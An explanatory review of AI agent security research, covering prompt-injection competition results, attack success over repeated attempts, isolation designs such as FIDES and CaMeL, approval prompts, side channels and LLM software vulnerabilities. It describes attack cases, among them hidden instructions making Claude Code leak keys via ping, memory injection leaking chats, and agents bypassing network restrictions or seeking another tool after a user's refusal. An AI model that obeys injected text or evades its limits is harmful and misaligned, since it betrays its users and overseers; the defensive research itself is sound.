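*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and Nova 2 Lite, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta SecAlign. Developers of several of these models helped to design and sponsor the contest, so it was not fully independent.

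Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios that counted, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini in all 37.

These rates depend heavily on the rules. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Gemini took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official rate. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and a real attacker would rarely know so much.

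Attacks that worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks in the test set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks in the set that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker doesn't always have to start from scratch for each target.

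Those models are all old now. Newer ones appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks with private test items and includes model reports from November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's injection results within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

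Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also works with the companies it rates. Every model faced the same benchmark, so differences in method can't explain the gap between 2% and 94%. For a company that wants a model to read strangers' emails, the choice of model may matter more than any detector it adds. The worst-scoring models have openly downloadable weights, and a company that runs one itself also can't rely on a provider's filters.

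Even a good score depends on the scenarios tested. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight leading models as office agents in the 147 attack scenarios of *ENT-IPI Bench*, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results, but low failure rates in other tests don't rule out weaknesses in particular kinds of office work.

### Five hundred attempts against a 99% filter

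Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker may try 500 times. If every attempt has the same 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993$$

The attacker should expect about five successes and has an even chance of succeeding at least once by attempt 69. A filter that stops 99.99% of attempts would still leave the attacker about a 5% chance of getting through at least once.

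Published results show that real attempts aren't independent. The table compares the reported success rate after several attempts with the rate expected from the single-attempt figure if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | After several attempts | Prediction if independent |
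|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The reported figures are all lower than the predictions, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Imagine that the 1% average comes from one task in ten where attacks work 10% of the time, and nine where they never work. After 500 attempts the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak task and still has no success on the others. Averaged over all the tasks, the success rate is 10% rather than 99.3%. In general, if the chance *p* differs from one target to another,

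$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^{n}\right]\le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^{n}$$

so for a given average, variation between targets lowers the share that falls after *n* attempts.

An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. If the 99% figure came from a static test, it may not apply even to a skilled attacker's first attempt. Meta SecAlign stopped 95% of static attacks, but the search defeated it in 96% of cases.

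Defenders can also learn from repeated attempts. A provider may suspend an account after 20 blocked attempts, and a manager who receives 500 strange emails will presumably notice. Attackers can avoid this by rehearsing elsewhere or by sending one email to each of 500 companies. If the emails are identical and the companies all use the same filter, the attack will tend to have the same result at each company. Most likely no company is harmed, but there is a small chance that nearly all of them are.

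*Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and using controls outside the model to limit what it can do. The conjecture is unproven, and the falling attack success rates for the best models are evidence against it. But even if the conjecture is false, a 2% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts is too high for a company if one success can empty its document store.

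### Copying a model through its answers

Repeated queries also let an attacker copy a model without breaking into the servers that hold it. The attacker sends many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy won't always match the original, but it may be good enough for the tasks the attacker cares about. Each answer reveals more about the model if the service returns the probability of each possible token along with the text.

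Providers can withhold or round those probabilities, limit each account's queries, and look for accounts that query a subject too systematically. They can also watermark the output by slightly favouring certain words, which may help prove copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. Each measure has drawbacks. Some honest developers need the probabilities, and a large customer's traffic can resemble a copier's. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but any model's useful answers can still be used to train a copy.

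An attacker could use a copy of a model to practise jailbreaks and injections with no rate limit and no monitoring. But a crude copy of a robust model may not be much use for practice, because in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

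## Experiments on permissions, isolation and other service controls

Some malicious emails will get past the model and its filters. Service-layer controls limit the harm these emails can do. Designers assume that the model may already be following an attacker's instructions, so they leave the final decision about each action to ordinary software with rules that don't depend on an email's wording.

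### Permissions, sandboxes and network rules

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The company assistant has to read supplier emails and contracts and send messages to the warehouse, but it doesn't need access to the payroll folder or the ability to email anyone at all. The company can enforce such limits with scoped credentials, which are access tokens that work only for certain folders or actions and soon expire. If an agent runs code, a sandbox isolates that code from the rest of the machine, and network rules restrict which outside servers it can contact.

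*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* borrows the operating-systems term "reference monitor" for software that allows or rejects each action according to a written policy. The monitor protects a system only if every action must pass through it, and two of the paper's case studies show how easily designers can overlook an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a server responds. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and use `ping` to send them out as part of a server name. In the other case, an attacker's text got into the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then leaked the user's later conversations by loading an invisible image whose web address contained them.

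The paper analyses eleven attacks and links each to an information flow that the system should have blocked, and at least six to excessive privileges. The researchers chose the cases and judged them in hindsight, so these figures don't predict what share of attacks blocking such flows and limiting privileges would stop.

The monitor also has to act at the right level. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but it can't distinguish an email to the warehouse from an email to a competitor if both go through the same mail server. To tell them apart, the monitor must inspect the assistant's tool call, but the recipient's address doesn't show whether it came from the manager or from a malicious email.

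### The assistant under information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, records who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built such a design at Microsoft and called it FIDES. Suppose the purchasing manager again asks for a summary of the steel supplier's emails and wants the warehouse told if the delivery date has changed. FIDES could handle the request as follows:

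1. The planner, the model that chooses tool calls, reads the manager's request and searches the mailbox.
2. FIDES labels the text of the emails untrusted and stores it in variables. The planner sees only the variables' names.
3. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variables' contents. This model has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
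4. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the emails give a different date from the contract. Software restricts the answer to yes or no, and the planner reads it.
5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the new date. The planner calls the messaging tool with the warehouse as the recipient and the date variable as the content.
6. Ordinary software checks the labels on this call against the company's policy before it runs the tool.

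One email might contain an instruction to forward the contract to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only write text, and the instruction never reaches the planner. If the planner opens the email itself, FIDES treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks the messaging tool.

The labels combine by fixed rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If finance may read the contract but not the emails, and the supplier may read the emails but not the contract, the readers of a text based on both are

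$$\{\text{manager, warehouse, finance}\}\cap\{\text{manager, warehouse, supplier}\}=\{\text{manager, warehouse}\}$$

Let $\ell_f$ be the label on the decision to call tool *f*, and $\ell_i$ the label on its *i*th argument. The policy sets a limit $\pi$ for each, and the call goes ahead only if

$$\ell_f\sqsubseteq\pi_f\quad\text{and}\quad\ell_i\sqsubseteq\pi_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restricted than". For the messaging tool, a company could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted content. It would also have to accept the single yes or no in step 4, which comes from untrusted emails but is too short to contain an instruction.

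CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model. As Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*, CaMeL's planner turns the request into a complete program before any tool runs. The planner would therefore have to write the branch for a changed delivery date in advance. FIDES calls its planner after every step, which makes it more flexible.

FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer who sees a message go to the warehouse can still guess that the date changed. FIDES also treats its tools' descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in them.

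### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in runs without attacks, then the number of successful injections in runs with attacks.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
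|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks but made the agent less useful, and hiding untrusted text recovered some of that usefulness. The researchers' headline claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent had the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. A stronger model narrowed the gap, raising FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

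The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. The researchers inspected and reclassified three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded as successes against FIDES with policy checks. In general, they did not count actions that their policy allowed, or attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. A company might well object to a falsified summary, even if the assistant sent it to the right person. The version they tested left out the forced yes-or-no answer in step 4, so these results are not evidence that this step is safe.

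*AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a similar drop in completed tasks with CaMeL. In its test with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the protected agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected one.

Girrens and Wang extended the approach to agents that remember results between requests. Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of the result. An invoice saved on Monday therefore remains untrusted when the manager asks to pay it on Tuesday. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but enforcing the labels reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

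Most of SPA's measured security came from fixing the plan in advance. With the label checks switched off, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those four but lowered the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. This comparison may understate the value of the checks, because the attacks relied mainly on injected instructions, which a fixed plan already excludes. The attacks hardly tested the labels' other purpose, which is to stop false data from reaching a payment or a message.

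Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for popups, failed clicks and other surprises before seeing anything. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. An attacker could still make it follow a particular branch of its plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

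### False facts and broad policies

A fixed plan doesn't protect the assistant from false information. If the manager asks it to pay an invoice, an attacker can change the account number without changing the plan. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this general kind, which disguise untrusted content as trusted data, such as a sender's name, and contain no instructions for the model. These attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against leading agent defences that limited the success rate of injected instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%.

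Quarantining a model limits its actions, but its answers may still be false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a quarantined model drafting a reply can still write what the attacker wants, including confidential details it has processed or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

A strict policy that blocks payments to any account number taken from an email can stop a payment to the false account, but it will also block payments to honest suppliers who email their invoices. Girrens and Wang suggest setting different requirements for each argument of a tool, or marking a value as trusted after an explicit check. The second method could allow a payment once the account number matches the company's supplier register, but it would not help with a new supplier.

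Other tasks require the assistant to choose its next action based on untrusted text. "Do what the supplier asks in this email" is an extreme example, but even "add any meetings they request" depends on the emails' contents. Costa and colleagues found that the choice of actions depended on retrieved data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of those, as its designers intended.

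Vague requests create a related problem because they make attacks more likely to succeed. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking setting succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the request was fully specified and in 66.7% when it left the action itself open. A manager who names the recipient and the document therefore makes the assistant safer, but also less convenient to use.

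*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that designs like CaMeL also need someone to write a policy for each task. A rule that lets the assistant send contract details to "business partners" would allow a leak to a dishonest supplier, and the monitor would record no violation.

*CapLite* (2026) avoids much of this work by deriving its rules from the tools' descriptions. Before each action that changes something, fixed code checks whether sensitive values such as the recipient appear in the user's request. If the recipient appears only in an email, the system asks the user. An audit found no policy violation in 25,452 test runs, which is good evidence that the code enforces its rules but does not show that the rules prevent every harmful action.

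### Human approval

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, designers usually have it ask the user for approval. This works best for rare and important actions that the user can easily understand, such as a first payment to a new account. If the assistant asks for approval before sending every routine message, people soon stop reading the prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the consequences clear, for example because it didn't show what a script would do. Some reports involved both. The collection contains only problems, so it can't show how many bad actions users stopped.

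Users who approve an agent's actions automatically can still be supervising it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits files, because mistakes there are often reversible, but it can't recall a contract that the agent has already emailed.

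*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so developers shouldn't assume that repeated approval shows trust in the agent. When a user refuses, many agents look for another way to do the same thing. A manager who refuses one tool to stop an assistant from sending a document may find that it tries another.

Better design can reduce the number of approval prompts. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and shows the planner which actions the policy will block, so that it can look for a permitted alternative. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

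| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed for all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with data labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, information-flow control makes an agent more useful, because these tests compare it with an agent that has to ask for approval for every action. That comparison is fair for a company that already requires approvals, but the fall in completed tasks is more relevant to a company that lets its agents act freely.

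PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks a malicious eleventh item, the agent will trust that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users would stop any harmful action they were asked about, and the absence of successful attacks in their AgentDojo results depends partly on this assumption.

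On WASP, the benchmark for web agents, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. The user's task was always to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent could choose each step without reading anything a stranger had written.

### Authentication, separate customers and logs

Companies already protect other software with logins, encryption, separation of customers' data, and logs. These controls prevent the same intrusions in software that contains a language model, but designers have to adapt some of them to the model.

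Authentication establishes who is using the assistant, but the company must also decide whose permissions the assistant uses. If it searches every folder through one powerful account, a junior employee can ask it for salary records that they couldn't open themselves. Companies usually solve this by running each search with the user's own permissions, as they do with other internal software. The assistant then can't reveal more than its user could find, but a malicious email can still cause it to misuse anything the user has access to.

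A provider that sells the assistant to several companies has to keep them separate by giving each its own document store and memory. It must also check for less obvious connections between them, such as a shared cache inside the system that runs the model.

Logs need more detail than an audit of ordinary software may require. If an assistant sends an email after an injection, investigators need the user's request, the documents retrieved and the source of the recipient's address, as well as a record of when the email was sent. Such a log also allows automated checks. In CapLite's audit, a separate program reconstructed the rules from the logged request and list of tools, then checked every action against them. However, a log this detailed contains confidential text, so the company has to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

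### What encrypted traffic and shared caches reveal

Encryption hides the text of an answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Many chatbots send an answer token by token as the model generates it. If each packet contains one token, subtracting a fixed overhead from the packet's size gives the token's length. Because language is predictable, an eavesdropper can use the sequence of lengths to guess the words.

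*Whisper Leak* (2025), which credits Weiss and colleagues with the token-length attack, has the less demanding goal of inferring a prompt's topic from the pattern of packet sizes and delays. Its method also works on services that send several tokens together. The topic alone would be valuable to a competitor who learned that the company's lawyers were asking about a merger. *NetEcho* (2025) examines seven common ways of deploying chatbots and explains how an observer can estimate the number of tokens in each packet.

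Eavesdroppers have long identified websites from encrypted traffic in a similar way, but answers sent token by token give them much more detailed information. A provider can pad packets to a uniform size and send them at regular intervals, but this uses more bandwidth and delays the answer. Sending the whole answer at once hides the individual tokens but still reveals the answer's approximate length.

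Techniques that make models faster can leak information too. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, so predictable passages arrive faster than others. Many services also cache the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts with the same words. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains how an attacker can exploit this cache by sending guesses and timing the responses. A quick response suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with that beginning, and the attacker may recover the rest by extending each correct guess.

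Giving each customer a separate cache closes this route between companies, but the provider loses some of the savings. The customer can't make this change itself, so it has to ask the provider, and it may not know that a cache exists.

### Limits on runaway costs

A web service traditionally protects itself from overload by limiting the number of requests per minute. That limit is less useful for an agent, because one request can lead to any number of model calls. In a simple agent, each call also processes everything that came before it. If every tool result adds *k* tokens to the history, *n* calls process about

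$$k\,(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per result, five calls process 30,000 tokens and 50 calls process 2.55 million. Ten times as many calls therefore require 85 times as much processing, though caching can reduce the bill.

Attackers can exploit this growth without causing a visible failure. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool whose replies keep the agent making further calls before it gives the correct answer. Capping the length of each response doesn't limit the total cost, which builds up over many calls. The company may not notice the extra cost until it gets the bill.

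*Clawdrain* (2026) notes that few studies have measured such attacks on deployed agents. But agents can overspend without an attacker, and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets. Companies therefore have reason to limit what agents can spend even if they think an attack is unlikely.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose giving each step of a task a token budget and enforcing it outside the model. All steps share one reserve for recovering from errors. The agent cannot refill this reserve, so it can't keep using tokens by repeatedly failing and retrying. They report that the design bounds total token use and preserves ordinary performance, provided that the software enforcing the budget is secure.

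A company can more simply cap spending for each task and each user. One cap for the whole company would limit the bill, but an attacker who used it up would shut the assistant down for everybody. Small separate caps confine the damage, though an employee with an unusually long task will sometimes need an extension.

### Should security depend on the model at all?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's security shouldn't depend on the model behaving well. An operating system can deny a program access to a file without determining whether the program is well-behaved, and a monitor can likewise restrict an agent regardless of the model's intentions. The paper claims that written policies have three advantages. People can see why the monitor allowed or refused an action, and they can check the rules without trying every possible attack. A stricter version of a rule also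 still prohibits everything the original did, whereas retraining a model gives no such assurance.

The researchers discuss the objection that capable agents will break out of any containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did bypass network restrictions by going through a shared service for downloading software packages. The researchers reply that the restrictions were incomplete, because the service could make unauthorised requests for the agents. This is a fair diagnosis, but anyone can call a failed containment incomplete afterwards. It is harder to say whether a company can find every such gap beforehand.

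The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a reliable method for turning a request such as "sort out the steel delivery" into a precise policy. If a language model writes the policy, security again depends on a model. If people write it, they may make it too broad to stop an attack or too narrow for the assistant to do its job. The best models have also become much harder to manipulate, so when the task is drafting a summary or searching public documents, an occasional mistake by the model may do less harm than completing half as many tasks.

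This reply doesn't justify letting the model alone decide whether to pay a new account or send a contract outside the company. Such actions are few, and a company can describe them precisely without predicting everything a manager might ask. It could block them by default, allow them for approved accounts and addresses, and ask a person about the rest.

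## What vulnerability records and code studies show

Security controls can only protect a system if their own code is correct, and code often has bugs. Researchers and companies publish many of these bugs in databases such as CVE. The records can help companies learn which mistakes developers make and whether fixes remain effective, but they don't measure how often attackers succeed.

### 529 vulnerabilities in the LLM supply chain

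Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), analysed 529 vulnerabilities in software used to build and run LLM systems. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for terms such as "LLM" and "GPT" and kept projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks), more than 30 issues and an update within the past year. After they removed tutorials and other irrelevant results by hand, 567 repositories remained.

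The researchers then collected 4,157 reports from vulnerability databases, security companies and huntr, a site that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing old, irrelevant and duplicate reports, they read 597 and kept 529. These came from 75 projects and covered January 2023 to October 2024.

Huntr supplied 397 of the 597 reports, so the collection partly reflects where people looked for vulnerabilities to earn rewards. Four projects (AnythingLLM, MLflow, Lunary and PaddlePaddle) account for 178 of the 529 vulnerabilities. Their code may be worse than average, or more people may have examined it.

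Wang and colleagues assigned each vulnerability to one of 13 stages in the life cycle of an LLM system.

| Stage | What the software does | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Application and front end | Gives users a chat page or other interface | 210 |
| Logging and operations | Tracks experiments, prompts and model versions | 124 |
| Training framework | Trains and fine-tunes models | 67 |
| Orchestration framework | Connects model calls and tools into a workflow | 33 |
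| Data indexing | Prepares documents for search | 21 |
| Model serving | Makes a model available to other programs | 21 |
| Gateway | Offers one interface to several models | 10 |
| RAG | Retrieves documents for the model | 9 |
| Vector database | Stores embeddings | 8 |
| Data pipeline | Moves and converts data | 8 |
| Quantization | Compresses models | 7 |
| Inference | Runs the model | 7 |
| Plugins and external tools | Extend what the model can do | 4 |

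The study places 226 of the 529 vulnerabilities in a "model layer", meaning the software that trains, tracks and runs models. Under this report's definitions, nearly all 529 belong to the service layer, because developers can fix them by changing ordinary code. The low count for plugins and tools is out of date, since Anthropic published MCP a month after data collection ended.

### Root causes

Two researchers labelled the root causes. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 at first and rose to 0.91 on a new batch after they clarified the guidelines. Their taxonomy has four categories and 11 subcategories.

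| Category | Subcategories | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Improper control of a resource | Path traversal (130), references that outsiders control (45), code loaded while the program runs (27), uncontrolled resource use (18), out-of-range access (6) | 242 |
| Improper neutralization | Injection (133) | 133 |
| Improper access control | Authorization (32), privilege management (29), origin checks (15) | 65 |
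| Calculation and exception errors | Incorrect calculation (8), mishandled exceptions (6) | 14 |
| Others | – | 75 |

The subcategories in the first and third rows add up to 226 and 76, not 242 and 65. The detailed table also lists 80 "others" instead of 75, so both versions total 529. The researchers may have reclassified some vulnerabilities and updated only part of the paper. Both versions put the categories in the same order.

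Path traversal, the largest subcategory, lets an attacker supply a file name that leads outside the folder a program is meant to use. In TorchServe, which serves models to other programs, an attacker could upload an archive whose file names caused the server to write files elsewhere on the machine. An access-control flaw in Lunary let people who had left an organisation keep editing its prompt templates with their old login tokens. Neither flaw requires an attacker to manipulate a language model.

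Only 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities (5.3%) are labeled as improper validation of a model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 paper with a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities, similarly distinguishes "LLM-in-the-loop" from "LLM-ecosystem" vulnerabilities.

### From a question to running code

One of the 28 was in LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to a company's data. Its PandasQueryEngine component answers questions about tables. Suppose the purchasing manager asks which supplier delivers late most often:

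1. The component sends the model the question and a description of the table, and asks for Python code that will compute the answer.
2. The model returns the code as text.
3. The component passes this text to `exec`, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives.
4. The application shows the manager the result.

An attacker could instead ask a question that leads the model to write code that reads the server's files. The component would run that code with the application's permissions, because nothing between steps 2 and 3 checks what the code does. If the application also copies text from suppliers' emails into its questions, a stranger could attempt this without an account.

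The first fix rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names. Somebody then found a way to run malicious code without underscores, which became a second vulnerability. A list of forbidden patterns works only if it includes every dangerous one.

A stronger design would let the model choose from a short list of permitted operations, such as counting rows or averaging a column, and have ordinary code carry them out. The system would answer fewer questions but never run code written by the model. If a company needs the flexibility of running model-written code, a sandbox can limit the damage.

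Model output can cause similar problems in databases and browsers. In LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, an attacker could influence the database queries that a model wrote. The LoLLMs web interface displayed model output without removing scripts, so the user's browser could run them.

In 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues used their tool LLMSmith to search frameworks for places where a prompt could lead to code execution. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports early results that appear to come from this work: 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. The researchers also tested 51 applications and found 17 vulnerable. That share can't be applied to LLM applications in general unless the 51 were a representative sample.

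### Repairs that failed

Of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, 300 (56.7%) had a fix available. Twenty-four of those fixes (8%) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. Path traversal was the most common problem, with 11 failed fixes and 16 later vulnerabilities.

One such repair failed in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. Attackers could get past its original check for unsafe file paths by writing some characters in the encoded form that web addresses use. The repaired version decoded some paths twice, so an attacker could still disguise a path and delete files outside the permitted folder.

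The true failure rate is probably higher than 8%, because a fix counts as a failure only after someone reports a way around it. Companies should still install security updates promptly, but should also watch for later advisories about the same component. Developers can make fixes less likely to fail by testing them against many variations of an attack instead of only the example in the original report.

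### Familiar web flaws in LLM applications

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 studies and matches each of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications to a roughly equivalent older web flaw, though misinformation has no entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The table combines examples based on this review with the counts from Wang and colleagues, which include flaws unrelated to a model's output.

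| Familiar flaw | How it can return in an LLM application | Count among the 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Code or command injection | An application runs text that came from a user or model | 55 |
| Cross-site scripting | A chat page displays the model's answer, and the reader's browser runs a script in it | 33 |
| Unsafe deserialization | A program runs hidden code while loading a model file | 27 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A web page makes a logged-in assistant change the user's account | 15 |
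| SQL injection | A model writes a harmful database query | 11 |
| Missing authorization | An assistant performs an action that its user has no right to request | 11 |

Singh and colleagues match the risks by judging how similar the attacks are, and illustrate them mostly with invented scenarios. Their mapping doesn't measure how common each flaw is. It also omits path traversal, the most common flaw in Wang's collection, probably because the mapping starts from OWASP's list of ten LLM risks. A security team that used only that list as its checklist could easily miss path traversal.

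Some older remedies still work. An application can encode the model's answer before displaying it, so that the browser treats any script as plain text. Parameterised queries help only when a developer writes the database command and the model supplies just the values. If the model writes the whole command, the application needs a database account that can read only the necessary tables.

### Flaws in MCP servers

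*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) found 119 CVE records up to February 2026 that mentioned MCP, but only 24 met its criteria. Many of the others used the same abbreviation for something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Two researchers reviewed 30 of the excluded records and found that none had been wrongly excluded.

Of the 24 vulnerabilities, 21 were of high or critical severity and 18 involved insufficient input validation. Three critical ones were in Anthropic's official server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. One let an attacker insert commands through a tool's arguments, which the attacker might control through prompt injection. Another let a caller reach files outside the permitted repository.

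These totals depend heavily on the selection rules. The table compares this dataset with those in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) and *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | CVE records found | Kept | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 119 | 24 | Flaws in servers, clients and development kits |
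| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 116 | 35 | Flaws in open-source servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 146 | 63 | Server flaws that they could reproduce |

He et al. kept the fewest records even though they accepted the widest range of software. Differences in date may explain part of this, but a rise from 24 to 63 records would be poor evidence that MCP had become less secure.

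Sun and colleagues' tool, VIPER-MCP, searches server code for new flaws. It traces how a value supplied by an agent could reach a dangerous operation, then has an agent attempt the attack and reports the flaw only if the attack has a visible effect. In 39,884 repositories, it found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time the paper appeared.

The agents sometimes prevented an attack by changing a malicious value into a harmless one before they called the tool. In one case, it took several rounds of rewording before an agent passed the value on unchanged, and the attack had a visible effect in the eighth round. These changes offer some accidental protection, but developers shouldn't rely on them.

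If each flaw was in a different repository, the scan found flaws in about 0.27% of the repositories it covered. The real share is probably higher, because VIPER-MCP looks for only three types of flaw in three programming languages.

The researchers also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had found free of these flaws.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Clean servers flagged |
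|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 35 of 130 | 32 of 130 |

On this test, an alert from either of the older scanners was almost no evidence that a server was vulnerable. MCPSafetyScanner flagged more clean servers than vulnerable ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged nearly equal numbers of each. Sun and colleagues explain that these scanners often flag tools as unsafe just for being powerful and miss flaws deep in a server's code. Both were designed for broader checks, so the comparison may understate their value for other purposes.

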